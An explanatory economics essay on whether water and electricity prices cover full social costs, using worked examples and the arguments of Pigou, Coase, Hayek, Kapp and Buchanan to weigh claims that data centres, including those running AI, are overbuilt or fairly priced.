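# Whether water and energy prices reflect full costs, and what that means for how much AI and other goods to produce

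## How a price can differ from the full cost

Price affects how much water and electricity farms, factories, households and data centres (buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services) use. If the price of one more unit covers everything that unit uses up or damages, buyers will take it only when it is worth at least that much to them. If the price is lower, they use more, and firms that use water or power to make their products produce more than they would if they paid the full cost.

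People have argued for decades over whether farming in the dry western United States depends on underpriced water, and they now argue about data centres in much the same terms. Both debates often confuse whether the activity is worth having at all with whether the present amount of it is right. A price that leaves out part of the cost mainly affects the amount.

### The terms

Marginal cost is what it costs a producer to make one more unit. For a gas-fired power station, that is mostly the extra fuel. Marginal cost varies and can be far from the average cost. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a model of American electricity markets, puts the mean running cost in 2025 at about $47 per megawatt-hour for gas-fired units and about $356 for oil-fired units. One more megawatt-hour therefore costs much more to produce when demand is high enough to require oil-fired units.

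An external cost is harm to people outside the deal that the price does not reflect, such as the illness a coal plant's smoke causes downwind. The full marginal cost, which economists usually call social marginal cost, is the producer's own marginal cost plus this external cost. If one more kilowatt-hour takes 9 cents of fuel and upkeep and its smoke does 3 cents of harm, the full marginal cost is 12 cents.

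Scarcity value is what the next best user would pay for the same unit. If a farm pays $50 for an acre-foot of water (about 1,233 cubic metres) and a nearby city would pay $600 for it, the scarcity value is $600. Hanemann (2005), in *The Value of Water*, explains that most water users pay at most the physical cost of supply. In the United States and many other countries, the state owns the water and gives away the right to use it, although the American government collects a royalty on oil and coal.

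A subsidy is public money or a legal privilege that lets a buyer pay less than the cost of supply. Western irrigators got one when the federal government waived interest on the cost of building their dams and canals. But water can be cheap without a subsidy. An old canal whose builders paid off the debt long ago can deliver water at very low cost, and the price may be a small fraction of what the water would sell for elsewhere.

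### The efficiency rule

Economists judge quantities by the rule that a good should be produced until the value of the last unit, meaning the most a buyer would pay for it, equals its full marginal cost. Labour, fuel and machinery have other uses, so it makes sense to use them for one more unit only if somebody values it more than what the same inputs would produce elsewhere.

Borenstein (2016), in *The Economics of Fixed Cost Recovery by Utilities*, gives the example of a good that uses $7.25 of inputs and causes $1.75 of harm, so its full marginal cost is $9. At a price of $5, a person who values it at $7.25 will buy it, and the purchase destroys $1.75 of value. At a price of $12, a person who values it at $11 won't buy it, and $2 of possible gain is lost. Similarly, if the full cost of electricity is 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, a price of 8 cents encourages people to leave lights on, while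 a price of 22 cents may discourage someone from buying an electric car that would have been worth having. Retail electricity prices can be too high because a utility recovers the fixed cost of its wires through the charge for each kilowatt-hour. They can also be too low because the utility does not pay for its pollution, and data are needed to tell which error is larger.

Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that a country gets the most from its resources when the last unit of each yields the same value to society in every use. If the last unit of water is worth 5 in a field and 15 in a town, moving one unit from the field to the town raises the total value by 10, before subtracting the cost of moving it.

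### A worked example

Suppose demand for a good is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units and P is the value of the last unit to its buyer. The 40th unit is then worth 60 and the 60th is worth 40. Each unit costs its maker 40, with 30 going to general inputs and 10 to two units of water at 5 each. Another user would pay 15 for each unit of water, so the price of water is 10 below its full cost. Because each unit of the good uses two units of water, its full marginal cost is 20 higher than what the maker pays, or 60.

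Competing makers will sell at 40, and at that price buyers take 60 units. Under the efficiency rule production should stop at 40 units, where the last one is worth 60. To see what the difference amounts to, add up what all the units are worth to their buyers, which is 100Q − Q²/2, and take away their full cost:

- At 60 units the good is worth 4,200 and costs 3,600, a net benefit of 600.
- At 40 units the good is worth 3,200 and costs 2,400, a net benefit of 800.

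The market outcome wastes 200, all of it on the last twenty units, which are worth 50 each on average but have a full cost of 60 each.

Defenders of this industry are right that it creates 600 more in value than it costs, and critics are right that it is too big. The good is worth having, but the market produces 50% more of it than it should.

The gap between the two amounts depends on the size of the missing cost, m. The best amount is 60 − m, so it falls to zero only if m reaches 60, when the full marginal cost is 100 and no buyer would pay it.

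| Missing cost per unit | Full marginal cost | Market amount | Best amount | Net benefit at market amount | Net benefit at best amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 600 | 800 |
| 30 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 450 |
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 | −600 | 200 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 0 | −1,800 | 0 |

In the row for a missing cost of 40, the industry at its present size does more harm than good. Closing it would be an improvement, but shrinking it to 20 units would be a bigger one. So showing that an activity as a whole costs more than it is worth does not establish that the right amount is zero.

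Small missing costs cause disproportionately small losses. The loss in this example is m²/2, so a missing cost of 10 wastes 50 and a missing cost of 20 wastes 200. The loss also depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If demand is half as responsive (P = 160 − 2Q, which also gives sales of 60 at a price of 40), a missing cost of 20 puts the best amount at 50 units and the loss at 100. Estimating overproduction therefore requires estimates of both the missing cost and buyers' response to price.

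Water was the standard example of an old puzzle about the gap between total and marginal value. Adam Smith remarked that nothing is more useful than water, yet it will buy almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and a high price. Hanemann credits the nineteenth-century economists Jules Dupuit and Alfred Marshall with resolving the puzzle. Water is so plentiful that the last unit is worth little, though all the water together is worth more than all the diamonds. Where buyers can choose their quantity, the market price measures the value of the last unit and does not directly measure the total. Knowing that water is essential to life is therefore not enough to decide whether a particular field should get another inch of it.

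### Waste inside each unit

When an input is priced below its full cost, producers make too much of their product and also use too much of the input in each unit.

Suppose the makers in the example could install equipment that recycles water, at a cost of 8 per unit of the good, and so use one unit of water instead of two. They wouldn't install it if water were priced at 5, because they would be spending 8 to save 5, but they would if water were priced at its scarcity value of 15. The full marginal cost would then drop from 60 to 53 (30 for general inputs, 8 for the equipment and 15 for the water), the best amount to produce would be 47 units, and the net benefit would be 1,104.5.

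Against that standard the market outcome wastes 504.5, more than twice the earlier figure. Installing the equipment while still making 60 units would save 7 on each, or 420 in all, and cutting output from 60 to 47 would add only 84.5. A limit on output that left the price of water at 5 would miss most of the gain, because the makers would still have no reason to recycle. The same can happen with electricity. Borenstein gives the example of customers who don't buy efficient lighting that would have been worth its cost, because their electricity is too cheap for them to save enough on their bills.

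### Pigou's account and Coase's reply

Pigou gave economists their standard account of external cost, in which one person, while doing paid work for another, also harms third parties who cannot get compensation from either of them. One of his examples was factory smoke, which in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made people spend more on washing clothes and on artificial light. None of these costs appeared in the factory's accounts. Because owners base their decisions on their own returns, they do too much of such activities. Pigou proposed that the state tax these activities, as it already taxed alcohol. A tax equal to the harm is now called a corrective or Pigouvian tax.

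External effects can also be benefits. Pigou thought the most important case was scientific research, whose benefits go largely to people who never pay for it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, argues that firms do too little research and development because their return on it is smaller than society's. When an activity has both an external cost and an external benefit, the right correction depends on the difference between them.

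Ronald Coase thought that this approach started from the wrong question. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that harm is reciprocal. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would spare the doctor but hurt the confectioner. Coase argued that we must decide which harm is more serious by comparing doctoring with confectionery "in total and at the margin".

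He then showed that the two sides may work this out for themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy three more tons of crops, worth $3. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. In both cases he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than his other costs plus $3. The herd is therefore the same size under either law, though who pays whom differs.

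This holds only under conditions that Coase himself called very unrealistic. The parties must know who holds which right, and making a deal must cost them next to nothing. Helbling adds that neither side can know much more than the other about the situation. Coase accepted that private bargaining could fail when smoke harms a vast number of people, and that regulation might then do better. He also thought that regulators make costly mistakes, and that doing nothing would often be the cheapest course.

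Coase's railway example shows how making a business pay for the damage it causes can reduce total production. One train a day provides services worth $150 a year and costs $50 to run. Two trains provide $250 and cost $100. Sparks from each train burn $60 of crops. The second train therefore adds $100 of services but costs $110 in running costs and burned crops, and a railway that does not pay for fires will run it anyway. This is Pigou's case for making the railway pay. But farmers who can count on compensation have no reason to keep their crops away from the line, and Coase supposes that fire damage then doubles. Even one train would then earn $150 but face $50 in running costs and $120 in claims, so the railway shuts down. Coase calculates that two trains a day with no compensation would have added $20 to the country's total production, after allowing for the crops that farmers near the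 line would give up.

Coase conceded that different figures would give a different answer. His example is also a stronger argument against compensating the farmers than against taxing the railway. If the railway paid the treasury $60 a train and the farmers got nothing, they would still avoid planting near the line, and with the same figures the railway would run one train.

Bargaining could, in principle, fix the worked example too. If the makers had a right to 120 units of water at 5 each and could sell whatever they did not use, each unit of the good would use two units of water that they could have sold for 30 each. A unit of the good would then cost them 60, and they would make 40 units, without a tax or a higher water bill. The overuse in the example arises because the makers get cheap water that they cannot resell. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*,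 had similarly argued that a private owner of a natural resource earns the most by charging the rent that stops its use at the socially best point.

The two accounts suit different problems. A water right is something a person can hold, measure and sell, so Coase's solution may work where the law allows trade and there are canals to move the water. Air pollution affects too many people for anyone to negotiate with them all, and greenhouse gases affect the whole world. Hanemann, who designed water rates for Los Angeles, has doubts about scarcity pricing even for water. In a lecture reported by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), he said that people will pay to cover a tangible cost but will not accept a higher price as a signal of scarcity, and that governments should first settle how much water each user is entitled to. He is objecting to scarcity pricing as a way to reach the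 right amount of water use, and his objection does not reduce the water's scarcity value.

### Price effects are not external costs

When a large new buyer raises the price, existing buyers are worse off. Economists call this a "pecuniary" externality and class it separately from other external costs, because most of what the existing buyers lose goes to sellers.

Suppose a region has 100 units of power and households buy all of it at 10 a unit. A data centre moves in and the price rises to 12. Households cut back to 90 units and the data centre buys the other 10. The households pay 180 more for the power they still use, and they lose about 10 from the uses they give up, which were worth slightly more to them than the old price. Their total loss is about 190, while the sellers take in 200 more. The data centre pays 120 for power worth at least 120 to it. The region is therefore at least about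 10 better off, because 10 units of power have gone to a buyer who values them more.

Pigou studied hidden costs but firmly excluded such effects from them. Some towns in his day held back electric lighting to protect the earnings of their gas works. He called this reasoning a fallacy, because customers gained whatever the old producers lost through lower prices. When a new buyer pushes prices up instead, existing customers lose what the sellers gain.

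A rise in price often comes with real costs, though, and these should be counted separately. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres have raised American wholesale electricity prices, which generators earn in bulk markets, by 2 to 6% on average. They also track generation costs and carbon emissions. The extra fuel is a real use of resources, which a buyer who pays the market price covers. The extra emissions are an external cost wherever nobody charges for them. The higher price on the power that people were already buying is a transfer from customers to generators, so adding it to the other two would wrongly count it as waste.

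Lee and Schmalz (2026), in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills*, show in a simple model, however, that a price effect can become a real loss when households cannot borrow freely. A family already at its credit limit meets a higher bill by cutting other spending. When many families do this, the value of their houses falls, lenders lend less against those houses, and spending drops again. The cost of moving keeps families from escaping. In the model, the loss disappears if enough of the utilities' extra revenue goes back to households immediately, so the loss depends on who receives the money and when. Lee and Schmalz do not measure the size of the loss in practice, and their model holds the supply of electricity fixed. The mechanism is plausible for households with no savings, but it does not justify counting the whole increase in everyone's bills as waste.

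A transfer of money may or may not be fair. Households may have good reason to object when their money goes to the owners of power stations, even if nothing has been wasted.

The effect is different when the price cannot rise. If a city sells water at a fixed price of 5 per unit, and a new factory uses so much that the supplier has to turn away people who would have paid 15, their loss is not a transfer, because no seller receives a higher price. If the factory's use of the water is worth only 6 per unit, the community loses 9 on each unit, and that loss does not appear in the water bill.

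## The view that computing already pays for what it uses

In the factory example, a poor use of water crowds out better ones because the supplier's price cannot rise. Defenders of data centres think computing is normally different. The companies buy water and power as other firms do, they argue, and if they find the purchase worthwhile at the going price, that is good evidence that the use is a good one.

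### Hayek's argument from knowledge

The theory behind this view comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) that no single person or office can hold all the facts needed to use resources well. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. A central authority has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, even though those differences may determine the right decision.

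People on the spot still need to know how their choices affect everyone else, and Hayek thought prices gave them most of that information. In his example, tin becomes scarcer because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and users who can manage with less tin, or with another material, do so. The effect then spreads to tin's substitutes and to their substitutes, though hardly anyone involved knows what started it.

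We can use the same reasoning to test whether a use is worthwhile. When the data centre in the earlier example raised the price of power from 10 to 12, households gave up only the units worth no more than 12 to them. The data centre therefore paid at least as much for that power as the households would have paid, and nobody had to decide whether the computing was important.

Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, applies this to data centres. The best site depends on substation capacity, fibre routes, water conditions, land prices and customers' tolerance for delay, and officials cannot know many of these facts. If power becomes more expensive, one developer may shift its computing to off-peak hours while another drops a project that cannot cover its costs. Depp objects to general bans, such as New York's one-year halt on permits for the largest facilities, because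 they stop good and bad projects alike without helping anyone tell them apart.

### The case for equal treatment

Andy Masley, an independent researcher who blogs about data centres, argues that critics hold computing to a standard they apply to no other industry. An electric car factory may use as much water as a data centre, and both need careful planning, but few people treat the factory as a national emergency. In the interview *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he adds that people single out data centres because they are new, even though carbon dioxide emitted today stays in the air just as long whether it comes from an old car or a computer built last year.

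He also suspects that some environmental complaints are really complaints about AI. He imagines Catholic environmentalists who learn that Protestant churches use a lot of energy and call for the churches to close. Their figures might be accurate, but their conclusion would depend on their view of Protestantism. Depp makes a similar point using the economist James Buchanan's principle that rules should group people and firms by the characteristics that matter. A 450-megawatt chemical plant and a 450-megawatt data centre may pose similar risks to the grid, so the same rules should cover both.

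In Slow Boring's *There's plenty of water for data centers*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias applies Adam Smith's puzzle about water and diamonds to computing. He argues that a company that uses water to cool computers need not deprive anyone of a necessity. People die without water, but Americans also use it on lawns, in water parks and for ice that a bartender shakes once and throws away. He thinks that water is not generally scarce in the United States and that finding new, economically useful ways to use it is good.

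*Data Centers Use Less Water Than Almond Farms* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, takes the same view. It compares the 4.2 billion gallons of water a day that California's almond farms use with 46 million for data centres. To the objection that people can eat almonds but not data, it replies that people can't eat oil rigs or suspension bridges either.

### Tax revenue per gallon

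Masley compares data centres with golf courses in Maricopa County, Arizona, a desert county that includes Phoenix and has many data centres. He cites an estimate by Circle of Blue, a non-profit research organisation, that all the data centres in Arizona would use 905 million gallons of water in 2025. Golf courses in Maricopa County alone use 29 billion gallons a year. He calculates that data centres produce about 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as the golf courses, and so more revenue in total with about a thirtieth of the water.

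The amount of water is uncertain. Grist reports a lower estimate for the Phoenix area, about 385 million gallons a year, from the sustainability group Ceres. But both figures leave out the water that power stations use to supply the data centres. Orion's *Data centers guzzle Arizona's water and power. We calculated how much*, a repost of an Arizona Republic investigation, cites analysts who include that water and estimate that data centres use as much as 36,000 to 40,000 homes, or 20 golf courses. If two or three homes use an acre-foot a year, that is about 4 to 6.5 billion gallons, and Masley's ratio of 50 would fall to between 7 and 12, with data centres still well ahead.

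The larger problem is that revenue per gallon does not measure what a gallon is worth. Suppose a data centre pays $1 million in tax and uses a million gallons of water, or $1 a gallon. If it could cool its computers with air for an extra $20,000 of electricity, the water is worth only 2 cents a gallon to it, and it would pay the same tax without the water. Air cooling is a realistic option. According to Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026), Google's first data centre in Arizona uses it because water is scarce. Microsoft says it will build only zero-water data centres in the state from now on.

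Comparisons of output per gallon have the same weakness. Water Agenda, an Arizona newsletter, puts the value of the state's farming at about $0.001 per gallon and that of its chip factories at $0.50. These figures divide an industry's whole output by one input, so an industry that needs little water scores well even if the last gallon it uses adds nothing of value. Tax per employee makes data centres look good for a similar reason. In & the West's *Thirsty for Power and Water, AI-Crunching Data Centers Sprout Across the West*, an Oregon official compares $40,000 in tax per employee from data centres with about $800 from a Walmart distribution centre. Much of the difference arises because data centres employ so few people.

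Revenue per gallon is a sensible guide for a town that has a fixed amount of water, must choose between whole projects and is short of nothing else. Masley calculates that replacing Arizona's golf courses with data centres that used the same amount of water would bring in another $42 billion a year in tax. At the rate data centres use water now, that would mean more than thirty times as many of them, and they would all need power. The mayor of Buckeye, a Phoenix suburb that has welcomed a $20 billion data-centre complex, told Grist that the difficulty now is getting enough power, not water. Revenue per megawatt-hour would be a more useful guide for such a town.

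### What the defenders concede

Masley limits his argument to water and acknowledges "the very real problems with electricity use". Arizona's Family's *Data centers aren't the water villains you think they are, environmentalist says* (2026) reports that he considers electricity demand the more serious long-term risk. He accepts that data centres can strain local water systems and says one helped push up water costs in Newton County, Georgia. In the interview with Bateman, he also calls the air pollution from one of Elon Musk's data centres unacceptable and says noise has been a serious problem in Ashburn, Virginia.

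Yglesias wants more rational water prices, levelled across uses so that people can make appropriate trade-offs. Depp accepts that water use can be modest over a year but heavy in the hottest week, when a local system has least to spare. E&E News' *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure* reports that a data centre can consume millions of gallons on one hot day. Depp proposes that prices reflect local scarcity and that data centres pay the extra costs they create.

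These proposals for better prices fit poorly with the claim that computing already pays for what it uses. Yglesias would have no reason to call for equalizing the price of water if every user already paid what the water was worth.

### When a market price guarantees efficiency

A result called the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics sets out when markets produce an efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. Besides well-informed buyers and sellers, it requires:

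- no external costs;
- competitive markets, in which no buyer or seller is big enough to influence the price;
- clear property rights, so that each scarce resource has an owner who can sell it;
- no subsidies.

Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007) warns against treating the theorem's conditions as necessary for efficiency. They guarantee it, but a market may work well without them. Showing that one condition fails removes the guarantee, but a critic still has to show that the price is wrong and by how much.

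To argue that data centres deserve the same rules as chemical plants, the defenders need only show that a data centre causes no more unpaid cost per gallon or per kilowatt-hour than other buyers do. None of the four conditions has to hold for that. But equal treatment can still allow waste. If every user pays 5 for water that is worth 15 elsewhere, they all have the same reason to use too much. To argue that computing pays for what it uses, the defenders need all four conditions to hold at least roughly, for both water and power.

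Hayek himself did not think prices covered every kind of harm. In *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944) he wrote that the price system becomes ineffective when the damage from using property "cannot be effectively charged to the owner of that property". His examples included factory smoke and deforestation, and he accepted that direct regulation might have to replace the price mechanism in such cases. Smoke and carbon dioxide from a power station pose the same sort of problem. Masley treats pollution as a separate question, and Yglesias admits that a big new use of electricity is inconvenient for emissions targets.

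Competition is also limited, because households and firms usually have only one water utility to buy from, and a public body often sets or approves its rates. Hayek acknowledged that prices work less well as they become more rigid. But a rigid price may be too high. Masley cites research in which a 1% rise in a water utility's output is associated with a 0.16% fall in its cost per unit. If so, an extra gallon costs about 84% of the average, and new customers who pay the average price more than cover the cost of supplying them. That holds only while untreated water is plentiful. If the utility has to turn to a more expensive source, an extra gallon may cost far more than the average.

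A very large customer may also get terms that a small one would not. Fortune (2026) reports that a Georgia county retroactively charged the data-centre company QTS $147,474 for water, at twice the normal retail rate, and that QTS paid. When asked why the county had not fined QTS, the water director said that the company was the county's largest customer and that the relationship required partnership.

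Hayek also noted that when a price is rigid, other terms of a contract can partly substitute for price changes. In Arizona, for example, Mesa, Avondale and Phoenix cap the water that industrial facilities can use and make developers buy additional supplies if they want more. Large users have brought Mesa about 7,800 acre-feet this way, according to Grist. A data centre that has to buy its own extra water pays something close to that water's scarcity value, even if its ordinary water rate is low.

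Elsewhere, the problem is often weak property rights. Reason's *The Data Center Water Panic Has a Better Answer* (2026) argues that water is poorly allocated, and that secure, transferable rights would let new users in without harming existing ones. Econlib's *The Southwestern US has plenty of water* sees nothing wrong with growing alfalfa in Arizona for Saudi cattle if the price of water is right, but blames a "dysfunctional system of water prices" for a gross misallocation. Sarah Porter, a water-policy researcher at Arizona State University, worries that a city utility that commits water to a data centre now may have none left for a craft-beer factory later. If the data centre could resell its allocation, the brewer could offer to buy it.

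Simon Willison (2026) suggests that companies under pressure over their water use buy golf courses and turn them into public parks. He calculates that 40 of the 120 courses in California's Coachella Valley use as much water as Google did in 2025. Unlike paying a utility's standard rate, buying the courses would be direct evidence that computing companies outbid golf operators for water.

Subsidies are also hard to rule out. An analyst quoted by Circle of Blue lists tax incentives and low power rates among the attractions of Maricopa County. Arizona has since paused its data-centre incentives, and Axios reports that Ohio has paused its sales tax breaks. Reason complains that politicians are trying to exclude data centres from ordinary tax exemptions. If other industries receive the same exemption, withdrawing it only from data centres would treat them unequally, but keeping it would still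 leave them paying less than they would without it. Depp would repeal any data-centre exemption that a neutral tax system could not justify.

### A small share and a right price

By Masley's figures, data centres account for 0.12% of Maricopa County's water use, but that small share does not establish that they pay the water's full cost. A farming district could use 70% of a region's water, pay its full scarcity value and waste none, while a data centre using 0.1% paid 5 for water that somebody else would have bought for 15. A gallon pumped from a shrinking aquifer also lowers it by the same amount whoever pumps it.

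Masley compares giving up chatbots to save water with using a dropper to remove a few millilitres from a cooking pot. This is sensible advice for one person, because the effort outweighs the value of the water saved. The comparison is less persuasive as a defence of a low water price, because data-centre operators already compare the costs of water and air cooling and would take a higher water price into account without extra effort.

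A small share of water use limits the possible waste. Buyers take a unit of water only if it is worth at least its price to them, so the waste on each unit cannot exceed the gap between the price and the full cost. Arizona's 905 million gallons are about 2,800 acre-feet, so even if the data centres paid $1,000 less than the full cost of each acre-foot, the waste could be at most $2.8 million a year. Including the water used at power stations would raise that limit to between $12 million and $20 million. For comparison, Masley says that Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's most data-centre capacity, collects about $1.3 billion a year in tax from the industry. The defenders could therefore be wrong about the price of water and still be right that the total loss is small, though the gap may be much bigger in a town that runs short of water in a hot week.

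The same calculation is less reassuring for electricity. A 450-megawatt data centre running at full power all year uses about 3.9 million megawatt-hours. If the price were 1 cent per kilowatt-hour below the full cost, the waste at that site could reach $39 million a year.

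## The view that low prices lead to too much computing

Critics of the data-centre industry think that prices below the full cost are common, because companies profit from them.

### Kapp on shifting costs

The economist K. William Kapp stated this idea in general form in *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950). A company can raise its profit by making its product more cheaply, or by leaving others to bear part of the cost. Kapp used "social costs" to mean losses that a business causes but keeps out of its accounts, and that fall on third parties, the whole community or later generations.

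Pigou had described similar harms, but he treated them as errors in prices that a tax could correct. Kapp saw them as a regular result of the pursuit of profit. A factory that pays to clean its smoke has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so competition can favour the rival. Kapp therefore called for regulation and planning.

Data centres' backup diesel generators fit his description well. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of those in Northern Virginia, including many recent ones, are classed as Tier 2. Tier 4 generators clean their exhaust more thoroughly but often cost more and are harder to run. An operator that chooses Tier 2 keeps the saving, while people downwind breathe the extra fumes. Three of the ten counties where these generators cost households the most are across the state line in Maryland. American regulators assume that fine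 particles do harm even below the legal limits, so an operator could harm people downwind without breaking any law.

### Pollution, grid costs and tax breaks

Most of the pollution comes from power stations, not backup generators. Han and colleagues, including the computer scientist Shaolei Ren, estimate that American data centres could cause more than $20 billion of harm to health in 2028. This is evidence that power is too cheap, but they do not conclude that there is too much computing. They take no position on the use of AI or on whether anyone should build a particular data centre, and they propose moving computing work to places where the electricity does less damage.

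The economist Paul Krugman comes closer to that conclusion in *AI Is Power-Hungry*. He writes that American electricity pricing "effectively subsidizes AI" because ordinary customers pay for the capacity that utilities add to serve data centres. He notes that retail electricity prices had been rising at 9% a year, four times as fast as consumer prices overall.

The legal scholars Martin and Peskoe, in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, explain why a utility might offer data centres low rates. State commissions approve prices that cover a utility's running costs and give it a profit on what it builds, then divide the total among groups of customers, such as households and factories. A utility that builds more can earn more, so it has a reason to attract data centres with low rates. *Extracting Profits from the Public*, Martin and Peskoe's review of nearly 50 regulatory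 cases, found that both ordinary rate rules and secret contracts could be passing technology companies' costs to the public. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) lists the secret contracts among their particular concerns. Outsiders cannot read these contracts, so it is also hard to establish how large the discounts are.

Jacobs (2026) makes this case in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. He says he has found plans for billions of dollars of transmission equipment whose only purpose is to connect data centres. He also reports that demand from data centres adds as much as $9 billion a year to bills in PJM, a 13-state grid region.

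Other people's bills can rise because a data centre pays too little for its power, but a rise alone does not prove this. Suppose a utility supplies 900 units of power that cost 10 each, and a data centre then needs 100 more from new plants that cost 20 each. If the regulator sets one price at the average cost, everyone pays 11 per unit. The data centre pays 9 less per unit than its power costs, and the other customers cover the difference by paying 1 more on each of their 900 units.

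Now suppose that generators sell the same power in a bulk market, where the most expensive plant in use sets the price for all. The price rises to 20. If the other customers use as much as before, they pay 9,000 more, ten times the increase under averaging. Averaging raises their bills less but leads to overproduction, because the data centre pays less than the full cost of producing its power. In the bulk market, it pays that full cost and has no reason to use too much.

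Much of the increase in PJM seems to come from higher bulk-market prices. The economist Heather Boushey links a similar figure, $9.3 billion, to a nearly tenfold jump in PJM's capacity price, which power plants receive for being available at peak demand. Data centres already running pay the higher price too. The transmission equipment Jacobs describes is better evidence of underpricing, if other customers pay for it.

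Jacobs also mentions the worry that data-centre owners will leave before they have paid their share. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a line that serves only one data centre, and there is a one-in-five chance that the data centre closes after paying half. The other customers bear an expected cost of $10 million, which the data centre does not pay unless its contract charges for the risk.

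When a grid has spare capacity, a big new customer can also lower grid costs for other customers by helping to pay for existing wires. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*, reports that this was the trend until recently, but that the current building boom threatens it.

Finally, public money helps keep prices low. Boushey argues in *Data Burdens* that working families often subsidise data centres "three times over", through tax breaks, grid upgrades and a slower move to clean energy. The last two overlap with the costs that Krugman and Ren's group describe, so adding up everyone's figures would count some harm twice.

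The effect of a tax break depends on its design. An exemption on each server makes every additional server cheaper, while a fixed payment for choosing a site may change only where the company builds. If one state offers such a payment, it may draw data centres away from another, but if most states do, building becomes cheaper almost everywhere.

### From cheap power to too much computing

To show that these complaints mean too much computing is produced, a critic has to show that one more unit of power costs society more than the data centre pays for it, that the low price of power makes computing cheaper for users, and that the extra computing they buy is worth less than its full cost.

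There is good evidence that the price of power falls short of its full cost, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Han and colleagues divide each region's pollution among users in proportion to the electricity they consume. The efficiency rule instead requires counting the pollution from whichever plants run harder to meet the extra demand. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026) recommend this second method in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* and conclude that existing rules may not fully account for harm that varies with place and time. The charge for each kilowatt-hour also includes wire costs, which may offset part of the gap.

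How much of the saving reaches users depends on competition. Competing companies pass all of it on. A company with market power, meaning it can keep its price above its marginal cost by selling less, keeps some of the saving. In the earlier worked example, where demand is P = 100 − Q, a monopolist whose cost fell from 60 to 40 would cut its price only from 80 to 70. Cheap power then leads to less extra computing and more profit than it would under competition. In the LPE Project's *You're Paying Big Tech's Power Bill*, Martin warns mainly of a transfer of wealth to the shareholders of technology companies and utilities, which is a different complaint from overproduction.

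If the price of computing does fall below its full cost, the amount of overproduction depends on buyers' response to price and on how much of the cost of computing goes on electricity. Suppose the full cost of electricity is 50% above its price, a 1% rise in the price of computing cuts purchases by about 1%, and companies cannot change how much power each unit of computing takes. The results are then:

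| Electricity's share of computing costs | Full cost of computing above its price | Cut needed to reach the best amount | Waste as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.8% | 0.12% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 11.1% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% | 2.7% |

Even a large error in the price of electricity has little effect on the amount of computing if electricity is a small part of the cost.

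Krugman doubts that companies are unable to save power. He argues that smaller, more specialised models can do many jobs almost as well as the largest ones with far less energy, and that AI companies have had no incentive to care. That is too strong, because the companies do pay for their electricity, but a price that is too low gives them too little incentive to save it. The table leaves out this waste in producing each unit, which made up most of the loss in the earlier example of the water-recycling equipment.

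If companies could save a lot of power at very low cost, as Krugman believes, a higher price would mostly change how they compute and only slightly reduce how much they compute. He also says that making the industry pay would not end progress in AI. His argument supports the claim that computing uses too much electricity more than the claim that there is too much computing.

### Buchanan's objection

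In 1969 James Buchanan, the economist whose principle about general rules Depp borrowed, pointed out that correcting external costs alone can do harm when the producer is a monopolist. A monopolist already makes less than the best amount for society, because it sells fewer units to keep the price up. A tax on its pollution makes it produce even less, and the lost output may be worth more than the cleaner air.

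The worked example shows how this can happen. If the makers compete, a tax equal to the unpaid cost of 20 a unit cuts output from 60 units to the best amount, 40, and raises the net benefit from 600 to 800. A monopolist with the same demand would produce only 30 units, for a net benefit of 750. The same tax would cut its output to 20 units and the net benefit to 600. Without the tax, the monopolist produces too much only if the unpaid cost is above 30 a unit. Taxing it for the whole unpaid cost raises the net benefit only if that cost is above 40 a unit.

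Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, explain that two errors call for two policies, a tax on the pollution and a subsidy for the output. In the example, a tax of 20 and a subsidy of 40 would lead the monopolist to make 40 units. They think environmental regulators are unlikely to be able or willing to subsidise monopolists. A regulator who can use only the tax should therefore set it below the harm. The reduction should equal the output lost per unit of pollution avoided, multiplied by the gap between what a unit of output is worth and what it costs the firm.

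This rule also suggests that Buchanan's objection is weak when a company can clean up cheaply. The company then avoids a lot of pollution while losing little output, so the best tax stays close to the full harm. Using representative figures, Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann concluded in 1984 that the gains from less pollution would typically far exceed the losses from reduced output.

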